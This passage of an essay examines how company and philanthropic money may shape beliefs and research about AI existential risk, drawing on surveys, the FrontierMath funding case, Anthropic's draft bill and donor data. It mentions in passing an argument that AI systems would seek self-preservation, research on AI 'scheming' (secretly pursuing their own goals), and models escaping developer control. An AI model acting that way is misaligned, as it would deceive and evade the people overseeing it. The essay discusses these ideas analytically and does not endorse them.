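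If the sources are right, OpenAI is running its own studies and holding back the unfavourable ones, which is biased production. Landymore points out in *Closed Book* that OpenAI had long published work on the possible economic effects of its products. Readers might therefore not notice that it had changed which studies it released. But the public evidence consists of a farewell message and anonymous complaints, and it concerns jobs and growth, not existential risk.

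### Who owned the test

AI companies also fund independent organisations that measure AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, provided the data for Stanford HAI's count of notable models. In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. The best models at the time solved less than 2 percent of them. The following month, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25 percent. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the test, as Fortune (2025) reported.

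The disclosure left out who owned the problems. This became public in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained online that mathematicians who wrote problems for the test hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was preparing so that it could test models independently. Epoch could publish results for any company's model, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show anyone else the problems.

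Epoch shared responsibility for the secrecy. It needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, and asked for it before the November announcement. But the contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch admits that it should have done so more systematically. A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the arrangement "an incredibly obvious conflict of interest".

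No evidence has emerged that OpenAI cheated. According to The Decoder, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that the company had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. The case is a better example of a company gaining control over a measurement that outsiders rely on than of a company playing down danger, since a high score makes AI look more powerful and would, if anything, worry people more. The makers of leaded petrol gained similar control in Kehoe's laboratory.

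### Doubt as a political tool

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, considered whether companies might use doubt about superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) as tobacco companies had used doubt about whether smoking causes cancer. He called doubt "politicised" when people express it publicly for a purpose other than understanding the question better. He took no position on whether the doubters were right.

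Baum had three reasons to expect politicised doubt about the danger of superintelligence. Large companies might build it and would want to avoid regulation. Many researchers already sincerely doubted the danger, so a company would only need to promote them. And because nobody had built such a system, no observation was likely to settle the argument soon.

He also described why academics might dismiss talk of superintelligence even without any company's influence. Early AI researchers made grand promises and failed to keep them, and Britain's Science Research Council slashed its funding for the field after a critical report in 1973. Researchers who remembered such episodes might want to protect the reputation of AI research.

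Baum found only hints of campaigns to cast doubt on AI risk. There were no advertising campaigns, and the debate was mostly civil. Of 45 projects that aimed to build AI with general abilities, only two dismissed concerns about the danger. Baum didn't find this very reassuring, because Exxon's scientists had accepted climate science while the company publicly cast doubt on it. Such campaigns are also usually aimed at officials and the public, so one could succeed without changing researchers' survey answers.

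### Careful employees in a careless company

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, by Vojta Kovarik (not the historian of leaded petrol), is about what people inside a company come to believe and do, whereas Baum was concerned with what companies tell the public. Kovarik begins by observing that a company can't lose more than everything it has, so in purely financial terms the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy. Suppose a company has to choose between a 10 percent chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of 20 percent of its market. If its value is proportional to its market share, the first option costs it a tenth of its value on average and the second a fifth, so a company that cared only about money would choose the first.

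Its employees presumably wouldn't want that, but Kovarik describes several ways in which the company could do it anyway:

- *Hiring.* People who think the risk is small are more willing to take the job, and the company may prefer them.
- *Replacing dissenters.* An employee who objects may expect the company to find somebody else who will do the work, and so may see no point in objecting.
- *Dividing the work.* If someone needs three facts to recognise a danger, and three teams that rarely talk each know one of them, nobody sees the danger.

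Hiring can act as a form of industrial selection, with salaries in place of grants. A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose the true risk is 10 percent, and people's honest estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 20 percent. If only those with estimates below 5 percent join the company, the average estimate among its staff is 2.5 percent. This can happen without anyone lying or changing their mind, and without management planning it.

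Kovarik offers these as possibilities and doesn't claim to know how much each matters. An OpenAI employee who replied to the essay guessed that selective hiring was "very real", because many people who worry about existential risk refuse to join and others leave because of the stress. The employee doubted that divided information explained much. According to the employee, the company rarely fires anyone for such worries, but it gives more resources to work that is obviously useful to it. So safety research does best when it also improves a product or prevents an embarrassing failure.

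If worried people leave an AI company, the staff who remain will be less worried on average, even if working there changes no one's opinion. Departures from OpenAI in 2024 fit this pattern. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of highly advanced AI remained, and he thought the others had been "individually giving up". Miles Brundage, who led a team that studied how ready the world was for such AI, left in October. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its members elsewhere.

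### Do company researchers worry less?

If commercial ties lower concern, whether through selection or self-deception, people who work for companies should worry less about AI than academics do. The surveys show at most a small difference.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these surveys, carried out at University College London in the summer of 2024. Company researchers were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. When asked what worried them most, 7 percent of company researchers named hype, compared with 4 percent of academics, and 9 percent named jobs, compared with 7 percent of academics.

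Only about 3 percent of all respondents named existential risk. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure was much the same in companies and universities. But the company figure probably represents fewer than 30 people, so the survey would have detected only a large difference.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people and compared their average agreement with various statements, on a scale from 1 to 5:

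| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AI better at science than the best humans is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |

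People in industry were less concerned than academics on the first two statements and more concerned on the last two. Only about 18 respondents worked in industry, so gaps of 0.2 or 0.3 are very weak evidence of a real difference. Both groups differed much more from the safety researchers than from each other, and Field found most of the safety researchers through a fellowship in AI safety. Field also found that the least concerned people knew least about ideas in AI safety research, such as the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek self-preservation. This might explain their lack of concern, but they might also have read little about the subject because they found it unconvincing.

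AI Impacts, which regularly surveys AI researchers, provides the best figures on the probability of extinction. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* used the 2022 survey data and found that academics were more likely than people in industry to give at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similar. People in industry were more likely to give at least 5 percent when the question was about extinction caused by humans being unable to control AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it is hard to see why employment would have opposite effects on the two answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the median in the 2023 survey was at least 5 percent in both industry and academia.

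These comparisons would tend to understate the effect of money even if the samples were larger. Many academics have company grants or hope for company jobs, so they are not an unaffected comparison group, much as Kehoe's Mexican villagers were not free of lead. A better survey would ask about grants, shares and job offers as well as employers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts, some of whom may work for organisations with a commercial interest in AI, about 24 kinds of risk, but the results combine everyone's answers and so don't show whether those experts answered differently.

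### Why 3 percent and 5 percent can both be right

Journalists and campaigners can choose between two very different summaries of what AI researchers think. They can report that only 3 percent are most worried about existential risk, or that the typical researcher sees a 5 percent chance of human extinction or something comparable. Both are accurate, because the first is about which risk worries researchers most and the second is about how likely they think such a catastrophe is.

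O'Donovan and colleagues asked people to name one worry in their own words. Someone who thinks AI is almost certain to spread misinformation and has a 5 percent chance of causing extinction could easily name misinformation. Even if every respondent held that view, the survey could still have found that 3 percent named extinction.

The result also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers into 51 categories. "Existential risk" had 3.4 percent of responses, but "alignment and control" had another 4.0 percent and "advanced AI" 2.0 percent. Together these would make up as much as 9.4 percent, close to the largest category, malicious use, at 10.6 percent. Merging categories would raise the shares of other worries too, since nearly a quarter of answers mentioned some kind of misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

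*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports AI Impacts' October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. AI Impacts divided them at random among three versions of a question about the probability of extinction, and the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the version. Among the 1,321 people who answered one version, the median was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent.

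People who had never considered extinction have to give a number when asked for one, and 5 percent is a natural way to say "unlikely". Dietterich refused to take part because of the questions, Scientific American reported, and others may have done the same. AI Impacts replies that its invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent.

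That last result is good evidence that committed worriers didn't produce the figure by answering in large numbers. It also means that people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median answer as everyone else. The 5 percent figure may therefore partly reflect what respondents had heard from colleagues, as in the models where people copy one another. AI Impacts doesn't regard the numbers as reliable forecasts, but thinks they are useful because they refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

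Each side criticises the other's sample. AI Impacts heard from 15 percent of those it invited and points out that the London team's final sample was only about 4 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues note that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the AI Impacts survey. Who chooses to answer can matter a great deal. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a Harvard audience that had come to hear about the subject answered a very similar question, and their median was about 50 percent, ten times the researchers'. No survey has found a difference nearly that large between researchers with different employers. Both big surveys are also dated, because AI systems have become far more capable since 2024.

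### Insiders who warn

Unlike tobacco executives, some heads of AI companies are among those who warn most loudly about their own product. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

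Other prominent figures have worked for such companies and reached very different conclusions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe. Paul Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI, gave 46 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who spent a decade at Google, gave 10 to 20 percent. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, gave less than 0.01 percent. The highest estimate is thousands of times the lowest, so company pay can't explain much of their disagreement. But these three are famous partly for their views, and may not resemble the thousands of less well-known employees. The OpenAI employee who replied to Kovarik guessed that the vast majority of colleagues didn't take existential risk from AI seriously. If so, OpenAI is roughly the reverse of Exxon, which publicly cast doubt on climate risks that its own scientists took seriously.

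The executives' warnings might also be good for business, which would make them weaker evidence against the influence of money. Even if the warnings are sincere, money could affect a different belief. Someone can think that AI may well kill everyone and still build it because they think a less careful company would otherwise build it first. Another reader of Kovarik's essay thought this reasoning was common and sometimes sensible, but worried that people in so many companies believed their own company was the one to trust with the power. Most of them must be wrong, and they each have a financial incentive not to notice.

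## Do warnings of catastrophe serve AI companies?

Many critics of AI companies think that money pushes the companies' leaders towards alarm, not towards reassurance. If they are right, an executive who warns of extinction is a poor witness, and researchers who share the fear may have picked up a belief that suits the industry. The critics make three separate claims:

- *Advertising.* A product that might end the world must be very powerful, so the warning impresses investors and customers. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, traces the charge of hype mainly to critics on the left.
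- *Regulatory capture.* Warnings lead governments to write rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, hold this view.
- *Distraction.* Talk of future catastrophe draws attention from harm that AI does now, such as discrimination and deepfakes. AI ethics researchers such as Alex Hanna and Emily Bender have argued this, and so has AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decisions.

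### Warnings as advertising

If warnings of catastrophe sold AI, we would expect the companies that gain most from excitement about AI to warn the most. In December 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and Lovely found that Elon Musk was the only current head of one of them who had explicitly said AI could cause extinction. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training large models, had compared AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia evidently didn't need such warnings to grow, since its value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years. Google's chief executive was a partial exception, having spoken of humanity losing control of the technology.

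The claim could still be true of younger companies, which had no profits to show investors. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said that AI could lead to human extinction. But Lovely found that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic sounded more cheerful as their companies grew. Perhaps they no longer needed the publicity, or investors and lawyers had made them cautious, or they had changed their minds.

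Amodei's warnings have since become more alarming again. On 12 September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down, while hardware companies publicly disputed the danger (Zhou, 2026, *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*). Six weeks later Anthropic filed to sell shares on the stock market. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus to risks (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). SpaceX, which also develops AI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them in its own. The risks Anthropic listed ranged from "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" to damage to Amodei's reputation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

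Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reports that investors bought $81.3 billion of the company's shares in November and that the price closed 17 percent higher on the first day. The warning didn't deter these investors, but this doesn't show that it attracted them, because securities law requires a company to list its risks and investors had plenty of other reasons to want the shares. The founders' letter in the prospectus comes closer to advertising. The founders write of AI that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", which is both a warning and a sales pitch, and the company presents the share sale as a step towards reducing the danger.

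Investment in AI and public talk of extinction both rose after late 2022, but that also doesn't show that the talk attracted the investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT's release impressed investors and the rush to build more such systems worried people.

Nobody seems to have run the direct test of showing investors or customers the same product with and without a warning. Among the wider public, warnings may do a company more harm than good. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge (2026) that companies had underestimated public anger at data centres and at inescapable AI systems that might take people's jobs and "maybe kill us all".

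### Rules that only large companies can meet

In 2023 Andreessen said that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel", in which nobody could enter the AI business without large legal teams (Fortune, 2023). His firm, a16z, calls this a case of "baptists and bootleggers", after the idea that both sincere campaigners against alcohol and the bootleggers who sold it gained from Prohibition. On this account, the people who warn of catastrophe may be sincere, and the companies merely profit from their warnings.

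Sacks was blunter, accusing Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blaming the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In September 2026 he suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, which had set off new calls for reform (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Yet in June 2026, while complaining of a "moral panic", he had described Anthropic's Mythos model as "at the level of a cyber weapon" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

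Both men have a financial stake. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, and Sacks made much of his fortune from technology investments, as Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* notes. The mechanism could still be real. Suppose a rule costs every AI developer $20 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue loses 0.2 percent of it, and a start-up with $40 million loses half. But if the rule exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the start-up pays nothing and the large company is at a slight disadvantage. Whether a safety rule protects large companies therefore depends on details like the exemption. If the claim is right, companies that warn of catastrophe should push for rules that don't exempt smaller competitors.

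OpenAI doesn't fit this prediction well. In 2023 Altman recommended licences for AI systems above a certain capability, though he also said he opposed regulatory capture (Fortune (2023)). OpenAI, Google and Meta all later fought SB 1047, a California bill that Lovely calls the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States.

People at OpenAI have also given campaign money to oppose strict AI regulation. In August 2025, a network of super PACs called Leading the Future launched with about $100 million. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, and this network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and its other large donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general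 election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Andreessen has accused big AI companies of wanting a cartel, yet he and the president of one of those companies are funding the same campaign. Brockman's donations aren't OpenAI's, but they are hard to reconcile with a plan to frighten governments into strict rules.

Anthropic fits the claim better, because it both warns of catastrophe and funds campaigns for regulation. It has given millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the money on elections, but Amodei personally gave $1 million to Public First, as Sledge reports.

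The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York State's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Over the election cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats, and most of the Republicans either side supported lost their races. Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. The spending was meant to change who sits in Congress, and it had no obvious way of changing what AI researchers believe.

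Amodei answered Sacks that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", those with the most advanced models (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, The Decoder reported.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It is better evidence of what the company wanted than its public statements. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if all of these were true:

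1. The danger was foreseeable and imminent.
2. It threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.
3. It came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the judge wouldn't have to defer to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft didn't tell judges to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.

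The draft would also have overridden some state laws on frontier AI. It required outside evaluators to check the companies' models, but evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the company they were checking. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Hashim and other safety advocates thought the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Hashim did prefer Anthropic's provisions on company security and models that escape control.

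Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the draft bill's language on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino also said that the draft turned proposals the company had made publicly for months into bill text, and that it left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz replied that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for.

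The draft seems to serve the company's own interests, but not in the way Sacks describes. Cheap audits wouldn't keep many start-ups out of the market, and overriding state laws would undo part of the "frenzy" that he blamed on Anthropic. The company more plausibly wanted protection from the government. If so, despite its warnings, it behaved much as companies usually do when they face regulation.

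The draft doesn't test a subtler version of the capture claim, which is that a warning about open models could hurt competitors even if a warning about AI in general didn't. A reader who replied to Lovely's essay pointed to research on Microsoft, which gains from exemptions for open-source software through its subsidiary GitHub. Microsoft also gained, as OpenAI's partner, when OpenAI argued that the most powerful models were too dangerous to release openly.

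### Attention to present harms

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) makes AlgorithmWatch's case by contrasting AI with tobacco. Cigarette companies asked for more research into a present harm, whereas AI executives talk about a future one. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 listed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In March 2023, Musk and other executives called for a pause in developing new models, but none of them observed it. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the warning about extinction, and moments later praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

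Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned this together and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked. The argument depends mostly on the order of events, however, and ChatGPT came out between the older documents and the newer ones. Kayser-Bril's view that the warnings hold off regulation also conflicts with Sacks's view that they bring it on.

Others had made the distraction claim earlier, including the editors of *Nature*, who wrote in 2023 that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar* disputes their view. If the distraction claim is right, people who hear about extinction will care less about present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February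 and June 2024.

The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in one newspaper's style so that they would differ only in content. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

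The existential headlines did what one would expect to people's views of existential risk. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The next table gives their effect on ratings of *immediate* harms, compared with the control group:

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Earlier study | Third study |
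|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen | 1–10 | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Five of the six effects are increases, whereas distraction would produce decreases, though only the increase of 0.18 was clearly significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in how much people thought the harms would matter. It narrowly missed significance after the correction ($p = 0.051$), so it shouldn't be ignored, but the third study, which was larger, didn't reproduce it. The 95 percent confidence interval in that study, calculated from the published $p$-value of 0.45, runs from about −0.18 to +0.40, which is consistent with only a very small fall. Participants in every group of the third study also thought AI more likely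 to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which worrying about one danger makes a person worry less about another. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, since participants read only five headlines. Critics such as Hanna and Bender are also at least as concerned with institutions. A legislature has limited days for hearings, and a grant for one topic is not available for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show how warnings affect funding or regulators' attention.

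Evidence about institutions is patchy. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated left state laws on child safety and civil rights alone, so it wouldn't have weakened those protections to address catastrophic risk. *Examining Popular Arguments* considers the agreements that stopped departing OpenAI staff from criticising the company. These agreements restricted criticism of every kind, whereas a company that wanted to use talk of extinction as a distraction would presumably have allowed it.

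Warnings of extinction may be a poor way to hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for groups that campaign on AI, find that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement and that people respond more to threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. Stan reports that in November 2026, after more than three years of prominent warnings, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. This suggests that they still cared about how AI was already affecting them.

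### Whether the belief or the profit came first

In reply to all three claims, Lovely argues that the fear is older than the companies. Altman published his line about the "greatest threat" to humanity on his blog in February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's formal founding. Musk was already warning about AI in 2014, when Zuckerberg invited him to a meeting, hoping he would tone down his warnings. According to a book that Lovely cites, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI. So at least one large company saw such warnings as bad for business.

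People outside the companies share the fear. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, stayed in academia and became one of the most prominent people to warn of extinction. In October 2026 Transformer, the publication Hashim writes for, ran an article in which he advised people who prioritise safety to leave frontier AI companies, which someone acting on the industry's behalf would be unlikely to do. If company money had created the belief, company researchers would probably hold it more strongly than academics do, but surveys don't show this.

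This makes it very unlikely that the belief began as a way to make money. Some founders probably started a company because they already believed AI was dangerous and wanted careful people to build it. Anthropic's founders give this reason in their letter to investors. Lovely also quotes an employee of a leading AI company who had discussed the subject privately with "basically everyone relevant" and thought the concern was usually genuine, although an anonymous colleague is not a neutral judge.

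A belief that began honestly can still be useful to a company now. The drug companies didn't invent the idea that suppressing irregular heartbeats would save lives, but they made its supporters prominent. An AI company could do the same for people who sincerely fear AI, or choose when to repeat the warning and which version to stress. Altman's emphasis changed a good deal. In November 2023 he said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct", and in a September 2024 essay about the future of AI, the only specific drawback he named was disruption to jobs.

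The difference affects how much a reader should discount the warning itself. Executives' claims about how to respond to the danger, such as that their own company should keep building AI under rules it finds acceptable, warrant more skepticism than the warning does. Bengio shares their fear but has drawn nearly the opposite conclusion.

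## Philanthropic money in AI safety research

A small number of wealthy donors who worry about AI pay for much of the AI safety research done outside companies. Unlike the makers of cigarettes or leaded petrol, these donors don't have a product that their view of the risk helps them sell. But many of the researchers they support would lose their grants if the donors stopped worrying. Some of the donors have also owned shares in the companies those researchers study, which could bias the donors toward downplaying the risk.

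### Who pays

The most complete public list of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund is a small funder itself and describes many of the list's figures as best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
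| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | not known | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Seven others | $32m | $138m |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied about 72 percent of this money in 2025 and expects to supply about 54 percent in 2026. Most of its funds come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. These shares are rough because Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 covers other catastrophic risks as well as AI, its public database omits some large grants, and some money appears in more than one row.

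The field's money is also less varied than the number of funders suggests. In its main 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34 million in funding from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and $29 million from Moskovitz. Both men also fund Lightcone Commons, a newer scheme. Two of its 15 confirmed evaluators, Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, helped choose Tallinn's grants the year before, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

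A grantee with several funders may therefore depend on fewer people than it seems. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters of the research group FAR.AI, including Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Fund. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences among the AI Safety Fund's own funders, alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

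Governments pay for some AI safety research. Britain's AI Security Institute runs a pooled fund of more than £27 million, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among its backers. An American government programme offers universities about $1.5 million per project. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* attributes the field's reliance on donors partly to federal agencies' limited interest in it.

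These sums are small compared with the money available to companies. The total Manifund expects donors to give in 2026 is about 2 percent of what Anthropic raised from its share sale in November. This is only a rough guide to the difference in resources, because Anthropic will spend the money on many things besides research, and AI companies also employ their own safety researchers.

Anthropic's success may soon change who funds AI safety research. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the initial price. The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety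 rather than global health, animal welfare or other causes. But if the founders gave a tenth of their pledge to AI safety over ten years, they would give about $1.1 billion a year, more than Coefficient's 2026 budget for catastrophic risks.

### Choosing people who already agree

A donor who thinks AI could cause human extinction will naturally support researchers who think so too. This is industrial selection. The donors also pay for much of the field's training, so these researchers' views could spread as the favoured methods did in Holman and Bruner's model. MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, depends on a few donors, and its applications have risen about twentyfold in three years. In 2025 Coefficient gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety and now offers up to $200,000 to people who change careers to work on AI safety or biosecurity.

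Donors' choices about whom to fund could affect what outsiders hear about AI risk. Suppose 1,000 researchers could work on AI safety and 300 of them think the danger is large. Donors fund 100 of those 300 and 20 of the other 700. Of the 120 funded researchers, 83 percent think the danger is large, compared with 30 percent of the original 1,000. A journalist who polled only the funded researchers would find broad agreement, even if every one of them had reached their view independently.

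It is not improper for funders to support researchers who share their concern about AI, just as cancer charities fund people who think cancer is worth curing. The agreement among these researchers is misleading only if outsiders treat it as independent evidence that AI is dangerous. Someone who thinks AI is harmless is also unlikely to want a career in making it safe, so one-sided opinion in the field doesn't prove that money caused it.

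A funder could separate these two effects by asking applicants how large they think the risk is, then comparing those it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. If it favored more worried applicants over others whose work was equally good, that would show selection. Following both groups for ten years would show whether the money also led recipients to train more students. No funder seems to have published such a comparison, so the available evidence is much less direct.

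Funders influence research partly by stating what they want. Coefficient recently invited people to found new AI safety organisations, and automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Tallinn's published priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI, although the Survival and Flourishing Fund tells its assessors they may look beyond them. These preferences concern topics and policies, and someone who doubted the danger could still apply to study how large it is. But a researcher who thought algorithmic discrimination was more urgent would get nothing from Coefficient's call for founders.

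Critics say the field's insularity could let shared beliefs go unchallenged. Transformer reports that funders and researchers often live and work in the same few buildings, and that many safety researchers publish on their own forums instead of submitting to outside review. It quotes academics who compare research on "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, to attempts about fifty years ago to teach apes language. They worry that a close-knit group expecting to find rogue behaviour will read too much into ambiguous results, and they think the risk is serious enough to deserve more careful work. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, which makes its criticism more credible because it had a financial reason to hold back.

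Funders may have changed which methods the field uses. Many new researchers have taken up mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal parts. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called this interest "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". If he is right, the case resembles how cardiologists came to count irregular heartbeats. But students may have just found the work interesting, and Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of it, so researchers can evidently still criticise the method despite its popularity.

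Complaints from people who know Open Philanthropy's grantmaking well suggest a different bias. In online discussions in 2024, several of them said it avoided the most alarmed researchers for fear of embarrassment and had discouraged people from explaining the danger bluntly to policy makers. A member of its staff has since written that people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should make their case loudly and repeatedly. Some of the critics had wanted money they didn't receive, so they aren't neutral. If they are right, though, the largest funder favoured a respectable middle position, and both sceptics and the most worried people lost out.

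That may be changing. The critics named Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, as one of the groups unable to get Open Philanthropy's money, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list includes $3.0 million from Moskovitz for Lightcone. Recipients still have reason to be careful about what they say. In October 2026 the fund withdrew a recommended grant because of the researcher's public statements, which it called "objectionable". It also says it won't recommend work likely to inflame public debate about AI.

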